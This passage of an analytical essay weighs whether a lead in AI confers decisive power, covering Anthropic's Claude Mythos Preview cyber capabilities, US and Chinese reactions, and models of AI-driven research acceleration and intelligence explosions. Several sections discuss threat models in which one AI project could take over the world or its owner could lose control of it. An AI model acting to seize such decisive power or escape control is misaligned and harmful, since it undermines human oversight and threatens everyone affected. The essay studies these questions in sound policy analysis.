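The repairs also helped people outside the project, since anyone who updates Firefox gets its fixes, including users in China. But Glasswing's partners could learn of flaws early and fix their private systems first. China's main defensive disadvantage was that it would fix such systems later. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC China, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, warned that Chinese suppliers would have to find and fix the same flaws alone, which would leave banks, power companies and hospitals exposed for longer.

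Offensive use could have mattered more, because stolen secrets or lasting access to foreign networks could have stayed useful after Anthropic's lead ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using the model for offensive work. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there, but it is unclear whether they took part in active operations. No public evidence shows what the agency achieved.

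### How Washington reacted

American officials treated the model as a security matter from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in Wall Street's leaders on the day of the announcement to make sure banks were preparing their defences. By 17 April, the Treasury and other agencies wanted the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They wanted it even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

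In June the government began to control who could use such models. President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The ban on foreign access came ten days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker, publicly available models could do the same things. If so, the government shut down two products worldwide over a technique that gave attackers little new ability.

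The ban showed America's allies that Washington could cut off their access to Anthropic's models. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI instead (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he kept the right to restore them. In these months, power shifted most clearly from AI companies and their foreign customers to the US government, which had shown that it could decide who used the best models.

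### How Beijing reacted

China's government and security industry saw the model as a threat. Anthropic's *2028* quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Quartz (2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems at will but China could not probe theirs. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared the model could become an offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. They were drafting possible countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies. Anthropic does not operate in China, so sanctions would have cost it little.

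In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Alexander Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers were building similar models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws and, much as Anthropic had done, gave it to selected security partners first. It planned to delay the open release by only two weeks.

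### Hype, or a temporary advantage?

Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called Mythos Preview the most powerful cyber weapon in history. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from the alarm because it was selling access to the model and, in the Glasswing announcement, urging the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

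The curl result and GPT-5.5's scores support Schneier's view on finding flaws, but his view doesn't explain the exploitation results, where the version given to partners was well ahead of any model on sale. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argues that the model was roughly what one should expect from a larger model after that much time, but that its hacking abilities had crossed a threshold and become dangerous. The lead could still be short, because a rival can cross the same threshold soon afterwards.

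Later events do not settle the dispute. Martin reports record numbers of known flaws but no proportionate rise in cyberattacks by September. That could be because the danger was exaggerated, as a sceptic would say, or because restricting the model worked, as Anthropic could argue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). But attackers evidently did not need the best model to do something serious. The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two apparent undergraduates, who used Anthropic's weaker models to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

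The evidence is more consistent with Claude Mythos Preview giving a real but temporary advantage than with hype, as long as the claim is limited to exploitation and to users who could act quickly. Goldstein's description goes further than the public tests support, because those tests did not include defended networks.

### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before an American lab did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to penetrate further into critical American infrastructure.

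The part about access is plausible. In Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026), ETH Zurich researcher Eugenio Benincasa points to the Chinese government's control over the cybersecurity industry and the legal duties it places on researchers. American agencies had to negotiate with a company that was in a dispute with the Pentagon, whereas Beijing could probably have demanded the model. Beijing might also have gained more from a short lead than Glasswing's partners did, because an intruder may need only a few good flaws and can stay inside a network after the lead ends, while a defender has to repair thousands.

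It is less clear that Beijing would have had the model to itself for long. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached this level of capability in April 2026, so a Chinese laboratory that reached it in March would have been alone for about a month. To be alone for half a year, it would have had to be far ahead of both American companies, but the best Chinese open-weight models were months behind. The laboratory might also have published the model, as Z.ai planned to do with GLM-5.3, and American defenders could then have used it too. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models closed, and a government that saw a model as a weapon could order them to keep it closed.

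The United States was in the position that Anthropic imagines for China. Its government could use the model while China's could not, yet five months later China's spy chief did not report an attack. Either early access achieved little, or American agencies have kept the results secret and their targets have not noticed or not said so. Even the scenario Anthropic imagines would have meant deeper spying and more sabotage, far short of a cyberattack that disarms a rival.

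## Why would being first to AGI matter more than being first with any other model?

Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview lasted about three months at most, and there is no public sign that it changed the balance of power between states. People who think AGI would be different mainly expect it to do the research that leads to further advances, rather than to be a bigger jump in quality itself. They think its owner would therefore pull away while rivals were still catching up. Whether that would happen depends on how quickly the owner's AI improves and how far behind the rivals are when it starts doing this research.

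### The argument in four premises

Advocates put the case in different ways, but most versions rely on something like these premises:

1. The owner of an AGI can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, so it gains a huge skilled workforce almost as soon as it has the first one.
2. That workforce speeds up research, including research on AI, so the owner's AI improves faster.
3. Faster research makes the owner much stronger than its rivals, both economically and militarily.
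4. The owner can do all this, and make its superiority last, before any rival has an AGI of its own.

If all four premises are true, the first to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. But only the last is about being first. If the United States and China built AGI in the same month, it could transform research, industry and war without giving either country an advantage over the other.

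The case for racing needs more than these four premises, because a person could accept them all and still think that AGI is fifty years away. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify three further assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country's security depends on who gets the decisive advantage, and that somebody else is racing too.

Companies already run many copies of ordinary models, but those copies do only parts of jobs before a person has to check the result, supply a missing piece or decide what to do next. An AGI could do the whole job. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect that once AI can do most or all AI research, human experts will no longer limit the pace, and AI may also ease shortages of chips and energy. They expect any lead to grow from then on, however small it was at the start.

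Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI labour, the cognitive work AI models can do, grows more than twentyfold each year, and argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If every developer's AI labour grew twentyfold a year, the leader would have between four and five times as much as a developer six months behind. But six-month leads in recent years did not make anyone dominant. The argument that being first to AGI would matter more therefore requires the extra labour to be able to do something that earlier labour could not.

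### How many AI workers one company could run

If a company's chips can produce *T* tokens a day and one person's daily work takes *w* tokens, the company can run *T*/*w* AI workers on the tasks its model can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated these numbers for OpenAI and its model GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for running its models. Chips rarely work at full capacity, so Epoch AI assumed they could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's middle estimate was 19 trillion.

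It is harder to say how many tokens a day's work takes. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, which is about five times as fast. As an alternative, it looks at how many tokens GPT-5 uses on programming tasks that take a person an hour. Each of these assumptions gives a different number of workers for the same 19 trillion tokens:

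| Assumption | Tokens per eight-hour day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| People think at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| People think at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 uses 100,000 tokens for an hour's task | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 uses 1 million tokens for an hour's task | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But if a model that could do whole jobs cost the same to run, its owner would gain a workforce of that size without hiring or training anyone.

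OpenAI has since acquired more chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million in the earlier calculation. If OpenAI still used the same share to run models, and the model needed the same amount of compute, the 7 million workers would become about 11 million. But an AGI might need much more compute than GPT-5. If it needed ten times as much, the number would fall to about 1 million, and the company would also want to keep some chips free for experiments.

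Other forecasts are higher. Aschenbrenner expected there to be enough chips by 2027 to run perhaps 100 million automated researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of that year a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of its model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

Even 11 million workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, which is hundreds of times larger, but a huge addition to AI research. Epoch AI counts roughly 10,000 employees at all the leading AI companies combined, many of whom are not researchers, so even its lowest figure of 400,000 workers is 40 times as many. In most versions of the argument, AGI therefore speeds up AI research before the rest of the economy.

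A rival with a similar number of chips could run a similar number of copies of its own model, so copying helps the leader only if its copies can do work that the rival's cannot. Anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can also run as many copies as their own chips allow.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lead

Nick Bostrom's version of the argument depends on the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. In his model, the speed of improvement equals the effort going into improving the AI, divided by how hard it is to improve. People supply most of that effort until what he calls the "crossover", after which the AI supplies most of it and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the online reading group on his book, Bostrom also expected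 improvement to get easier. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one.

Whether the first project gains a decisive advantage depends on whether its takeoff ends before the next project's begins. If a takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader will have had superintelligence for almost six months before the runner-up's takeoff starts. If a takeoff lasts twenty years, both projects will be in takeoff together for nearly all that time, along with many others. If a takeoff lasts about as long as the lead, the first project may or may not gain a decisive advantage.

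Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff makes it more likely that many actors will share power. A company that develops AGI commercially would probably license it to others, and competitors would have time to build alternatives. Paul Christiano doubts that takeoff will be sudden, but in the discussion KatjaGrace led, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

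By a rough estimate in the same discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to compete with the rest of the world, and Christiano thought that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output. The estimate dates from 2014, when it was natural to imagine a project of that size. By 2026 the AI industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A project that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same scale. So leading developers now start much closer to the scale needed to compete with the rest of the world, although their competitors have grown as well.

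### Aschenbrenner's claim about months

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He limited this claim to a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. His more general claim was about a lead of one to three years.

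He expects a rapid explosion because he considers AI research unusually easy to automate. An AI researcher reads papers, has ideas, runs experiments on a computer and interprets the results, so automating the work doesn't require robots or waiting for clinical trials. By his estimate, better algorithms had been making AI about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to 100,000-fold over a decade. He expects automated researchers to find a decade's worth of such improvements in a year or less.

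At the old pace, a company that is six months ahead has algorithms nearly twice as efficient as its follower's. At Aschenbrenner's faster pace, the same lead would make them about 300 times as efficient. If both companies had the same number of chips, that would be like having 300 times as much compute. He thinks a year at that pace would bring a gain comparable to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

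Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on research becoming ten times faster, even with a million times more research effort, because experiments need chips and automated researchers would have no more of them than human researchers do. He thinks automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times as effectively, by making fewer mistakes and choosing better experiments. He takes seriously an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who doubts that more researchers would help so much when tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Academics may contribute little because they lack chips, but that would suggest chips matter more than researchers do.

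Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, two or three years would produce a similar lead.

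The Gulf War example supports the claim that a lead of decades can be decisive, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly someone could create one. The coalition had already built its weapons, trained people to use them and shipped them to the Gulf. A country whose AI designed equally superior weapons would still have to do the same, unless the weapons were software. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show whether such a lead would overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would, but the political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

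AI companies have made similar forecasts about permanent leads. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have hardly begun, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. But in cybersecurity, open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the best closed models by mid-2026, though one would expect the gap to widen if the leaders were already pulling away.

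### RAND's first-mover problem

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe a first-mover advantage that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Mitre (2025) presented their argument to a US Senate subcommittee that March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators to imagine that a laboratory's next model could produce, "at the touch of a button", the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. The country with that model might suddenly have what he called a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return.

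A country with such a weapon would only need to stay ahead long enough to use it before its rival repaired the weaknesses or built the same thing. It would not necessarily need AGI, since a system that was superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else would be enough. Mitre and Predd's problem is therefore about being first to a particular dangerous capability, and Claude Mythos Preview was a mild example of a model with one. AGI matters because it might bring many such capabilities at once.

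Mitre presented the wonder weapon as a possibility and gave no probability for it. He also told the senators that in past military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. In his second problem, "systemic shifts", AGI would change the military balance in ways such as making hidden forces easier to find or favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. The country that reorganised best would then win, even if it got AGI second.

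OpenAI similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The marine chronometer, invented for commercial navigation, let sailors work out their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. This supports the premise that broad technical superiority leads to power, although a chronometer was useful only to a country that already had ships.

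### Why should level N dominate level N−1?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the most direct objection to the argument. They picture AI advancing through capability levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Advocates of racing seem to believe that AI at some level *N* gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level *N*−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no obvious reason to believe this. Very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country with today's AI but not one with only slightly worse AI. Perhaps dominance requires, for example, having level 30 AI while rivals are still at level 15.

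Suppose dominance requires a gap of *D* levels, the leader gains *v* levels a month, and the follower reaches each level *L* months later. At a steady pace the gap is *v* × *L*, so the leader dominates only if *v* × *L* is at least *D*. If *D* is 15 and the follower is three months behind, the leader must gain at least five levels a month to dominate. At one level a month, it would need a lead of at least fifteen months.

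AGI isn't part of this condition. Reaching it helps the leader only by increasing the pace or the lead, or by opening up some use for which a much smaller gap is enough. The objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who argues directly from "AGI is extremely powerful" to "the first to have it wins", because the second to have it would be extremely powerful too.

The levels have no natural size, though. It would be surprising if *N* dominated *N*−1 when a "level" is one ordinary release, but less surprising when it is a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Small differences can also be decisive in some contests, such as when a planner sets a trap just beyond what its opponent can foresee. The objection is strongest when a rival follows closely in small steps, as the leading AI companies have done so far.

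Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could open up a gap of fifteen levels. Each advance may take more resources than the last, while a follower can copy methods or distil the leader's model. A state might also steal the model or sabotage the project before it got too far ahead. They admit that these reasons aren't conclusive, because better algorithms could lead to still better ones and the leader could improve its security. They therefore lower the expected benefit of racing only "modestly".

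Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with armies that have nothing like it. That is much closer to level 30 against level 15, so his argument does not depend on level *N* beating level *N*−1. He and his critics disagree about how fast such a gap could open.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for anyone to control the AI, and an owner who has lost control has no strategic advantage. This is a strong reason not to want an explosion, but a weaker one for thinking that being first would not matter. The first AGI might still determine what happened to everyone even if its owner lost control, and the original argument would still hold if the owner kept it.

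### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be an important event. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a clear goal because nobody could doubt whether a test explosion had worked and because the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because they think no particular level of capability has special significance and AI affects an economy only as fast as people adopt it. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing they could act on.

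Part of their argument is that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, describes the state of the world as much as it describes a machine. For example, an AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. No laboratory test could therefore establish that a model met the definition. People would know only after using AI throughout the economy, and by then who built it first would be only a historical question.

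Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the ability to solve set tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give an AI by deciding what it may buy, operate or direct. The same distinction applies to the AI's owner. A government whose AI could run every factory in the country would gain little from that ability until the factories' managers were ready to let the AI run them.

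This is a strong objection to the premise that faster research quickly makes the AI's owner richer and militarily superior. If the slowest sector limits growth, as they argue, many new discoveries may achieve little. They do not think a shortage of new findings is holding science back even now.

The objection is weaker against the premise about AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks there, such as the cost of compute, the difficulty of collecting real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, and that rapidly self-improving AI might have sudden effects even if most of the economy adapted slowly. They want early warning of that, and they point out that "AGI" is a poor signal because a system could count as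 AGI without being close to improving itself, or the other way round.

### Kokotajlo's reply: gradual progress can still be decisive

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, argued that there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would at some point be able to take over the world, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no sudden jump. Critics often assume instead that if AI improves gradually, someone will always be close behind the leader.

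He argued from military history that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough with progress 10 times as fast. At 100 times the speed, about four months would be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology.

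Kokotajlo also argued that a secretive leader could have more ideas to use than any other project, even if most new ideas came from elsewhere. Every project can use the ideas that others publish, but the leader can also use the ideas it keeps secret. It therefore doesn't have to out-innovate everyone else combined, which some people had said no single project could do.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a follower can rediscover the leader's secret ideas ten times as fast. A one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks unless the leader builds up ten times as many secrets.

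The following example shows how much this matters. Suppose that ordinary progress produces 100 new ideas a year, so a 30-year lead is worth 3,000 ideas. The leader starts one year ahead, with 100 secret ideas. Its rivals keep nothing secret and never rediscover what the leader knows, which is generous to the leader. The time it needs to get 3,000 ideas ahead then depends on how fast the world innovates and how much of that innovation the leader makes and keeps to itself:

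| Speed of progress | Leader's secret share of new ideas | Secret ideas added each year | Time until 3,000 ideas ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 10% | 100 | 29 years |
| 10 times normal | 30% | 300 | Almost 10 years |
| 100 times normal | 10% | 1,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 100 times normal | 30% | 3,000 | Just under 1 year |

So gradual progress can produce a decisive lead, but only if it is extremely fast or one project does a large share of it in secret. Kokotajlo also thought a decisive advantage was still possible, though he concluded that his mistake undermined the core of his original argument. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the strategically important research when a takeoff of several years began.

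Christiano argued that a project that hoards its ideas may fall behind projects that trade with the rest of the world. Projects trade to get chips, energy, data and other companies' inventions, and one that keeps its ideas to itself has less to sell. Kokotajlo replied that a government could avoid this by taxing a booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up, but he was much more doubtful that a single company could do it.

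### Research automation as the real threshold

Another reply is that the important threshold is automated AI research rather than AGI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all of this research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Aschenbrenner likewise writes that automating AI research is enough to start the feedback loop.

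One reason level *N* could be much better than level *N*−1 is that people limit the speed of research until AI can do all of it. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research can then go at most 1/(1−*s*) times as fast as before. The limit is a little over three times if AI does 70% of the work, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. When AI does everything, people no longer impose any limit. The last few percent raise the limit far more than all the earlier ones, so a rival whose AI was only slightly worse might do its research at a small fraction of the leader's speed.

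But limited compute makes the threshold less sharp. If a chip shortage prevents research from going more than ten times as fast, the figure Aschenbrenner uses, then a company whose AI does 90% of the work has already reached that maximum. Automating the last 10% would gain it nothing until it had more chips or used them better. A follower at 80% could still go five times as fast as before, so the leader would be ahead, but by much less than its number of AI workers suggests. A more severe shortage would make it matter even less who automates the last part of the job first.

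Advocates therefore need to show three things: that research speeds up a great deal once people are no longer doing it, that the leader can keep most of the gains to itself, and that, before its rivals reach AGI too, it can turn those gains into something they cannot withstand. Showing that AGI would be immensely powerful is not enough.

Sceptics need to show either that something other than a lack of researchers would still hold back research, or that followers would speed up too and stay close behind. Companies' slow adoption of electricity isn't enough to show either. Sceptics don't need to show that AI will progress slowly. If several countries get superintelligence within weeks of one another, progress will have been extremely fast, but nobody may have gained much from being first.

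### No single arrival date

The best models in 2026 are too uneven in their abilities to suggest that AGI will arrive on a particular day. They can write a computer-checkable version of a famous proof but still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. Different companies have led in mathematics and in software engineering.

If this continues, one developer might have the first AI that can do all AI research, another the first that can defeat most computer defences, and a third the first that can do most paid work. AI could automate AI research while it was still bad at many office jobs, in which case any decisive lead would begin before anybody had AGI. Or AI could become better than people at most paid work while AI research still depended on a few things that only people could do. That would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without starting an intelligence explosion.

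Because AI abilities improve unevenly, a clear finishing line is less likely, but one ability could still be decisive. The unevenness also makes it harder for anyone, including the leader, to know when the important moment has come. In their papers, Sarah Kreps and her colleagues disagree about how dangerous this is. Kreps thinks the main risk comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and could attack a rival's project to prevent an advantage that would never have existed.

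*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants first learned of a Chinese programme to spend $200 billion and reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company told them it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI, and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had.

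Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage would drive an all-out race. They would rather the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, however it unfolds, than stake its security on winning. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted the government to have a way to find out quickly whether a company that claimed to have AGI had gained a lasting advantage or just released another model.

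## Does a lead grow when AI does AI research?

If AI speeds up the leader's research before the follower's, the capability gap between them grows even if the time lead stays the same. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on whether each improvement makes the next come sooner, and on how quickly followers get the same help from AI. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at leading companies, but none was visibly leaving the others behind.

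### The feedback loop

A company can improve its AI by using more chips or by improving its software. Software here includes the design of the neural network, the training methods, the data, and the tools that surround the model. Once AI does some of the research on software, its progress can feed back into itself. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

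1. A more capable model does more useful research work.
2. The extra work raises the company's total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

The effect can weaken at any stage. A better model may still be bad at whatever is slowing the team down, researchers may have more ideas than chips to test them on, and the remaining problems may be so hard that doubling the effort brings only a small improvement. So a company can have a working feedback loop without an intelligence explosion.

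### When progress accelerates by itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all of a company's AI research and the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the company run more or better AI researchers on those chips. But the company would find the easiest improvements first, so each further one would take more work.

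Their condition compares these two effects. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

To see why, suppose that doubling software quality doubles the amount of research the AI does each month, and that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

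| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

When *r* is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula predicts infinitely many of them within about 20 months. That is impossible, so the process would have to be stopped by something the formula leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency.

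Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If software quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, for example, *r* would be 1.5. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which would put *r* above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better AI within months, without more chips.

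But the number of researchers is an incomplete measure of effort. Companies were also giving their researchers more chips for experiments, and those chips probably caused some of the progress. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimate implies.

### What slows the loop

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows for this by using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates by itself only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

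A company may also need months to train a new model, however quickly its AI researchers design it. Forethought replies that better software makes training and experiments more efficient too. If training became four times as efficient, a company could repeat a three-month training run in about three weeks. But companies usually want a better model rather than the same one sooner, and any efficiency gain they use to improve the model doesn't also shorten its training. Davidson adds that some improvements may work only in larger models, so a company without more chips might never discover them.

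Research also slows as the easy ideas run out, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses them up sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. A company that wants to keep going at twice its old pace without buying chips any faster therefore needs its AI to become more and more helpful, or progress will slow again.

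At first, the tasks that AI still does badly may slow AI research the most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that a shortage of compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### A six-month lead at four times the speed

Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same normal speed and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates enough of its research to go four times faster. The follower will reach the same point six months later, but by then the leader will have made another 24 months' worth of normal progress, so the capability gap will have quadrupled.

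The time lead is still six months, because the follower now speeds up too and can cover those 24 months' worth of progress in six. What happens to the gap after that depends on what the leader's research does next. The table shows the gap in months of normal progress, assuming that the follower does everything the leader did, six months later:

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader returns to normal speed after a year | Leader stays at four times normal speed | Leader's speed doubles every six months |
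|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 18 | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| 24 | 6 | 24 | 192 |

If progress levels off, the follower keeps advancing at four times normal speed after the leader has slowed down, and the gap shrinks back to its original size. The leader has an unusually large advantage for about a year and a half. After that, it benefits only from what it did with the advantage while it lasted.

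If progress keeps accelerating, the gap doubles every six months and reaches 16 years' worth of normal progress after two years. Six months later it passes 30 years' worth, a lead that Kokotajlo's military examples suggest could be enough to defeat the whole world. The follower is still never more than six months behind in calendar time, so whether such a short lead can be decisive depends largely on whether *r* is above 1.

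*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on Eth and Davidson's work by modelling two quantities. One is how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, which determines how far the leader gets before the follower can respond. The other is how far software is from its limits. If the leader reached those limits within six months, the follower would start its own acceleration just as the leader was running out of improvements.

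### Do followers speed up too?

The follower might catch up faster than assumed in the table. Suppose a company builds a model that helps it build a better one, which helps it build a third. If the company sells the third model, a rival can use it to help build a fourth without paying to develop the first three. The rival also has an easier job than the leader had at the same stage, because it can apply better AI to problems the leader has already shown to be solvable.

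The leader can prevent some of this by keeping its best models to itself, selling weaker or more specialised ones, or limiting how much outsiders can use them. It could forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI, but this would be difficult to enforce because much AI research looks like ordinary programming. Anyone who stole the model could ignore all these restrictions.

Leading companies already have better models than they sell, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also says the companies use perhaps 10,000 times as much compute with their models as members of the public do. But a company that holds back its models gives up sales that could pay for chips. If it sells each model three months after its own researchers get it, rivals can buy it, and their AI researchers need never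 be more than three months behind the company's own.

A follower with fewer chips than the leader could progress more slowly than assumed in the table. With half as many chips, it could run only half as many AI researchers and experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, it would progress at half the leader's speed from the same starting point. It would then need a year to cover what the leader covered in its first six months, so the time lead would grow from six months to twelve.

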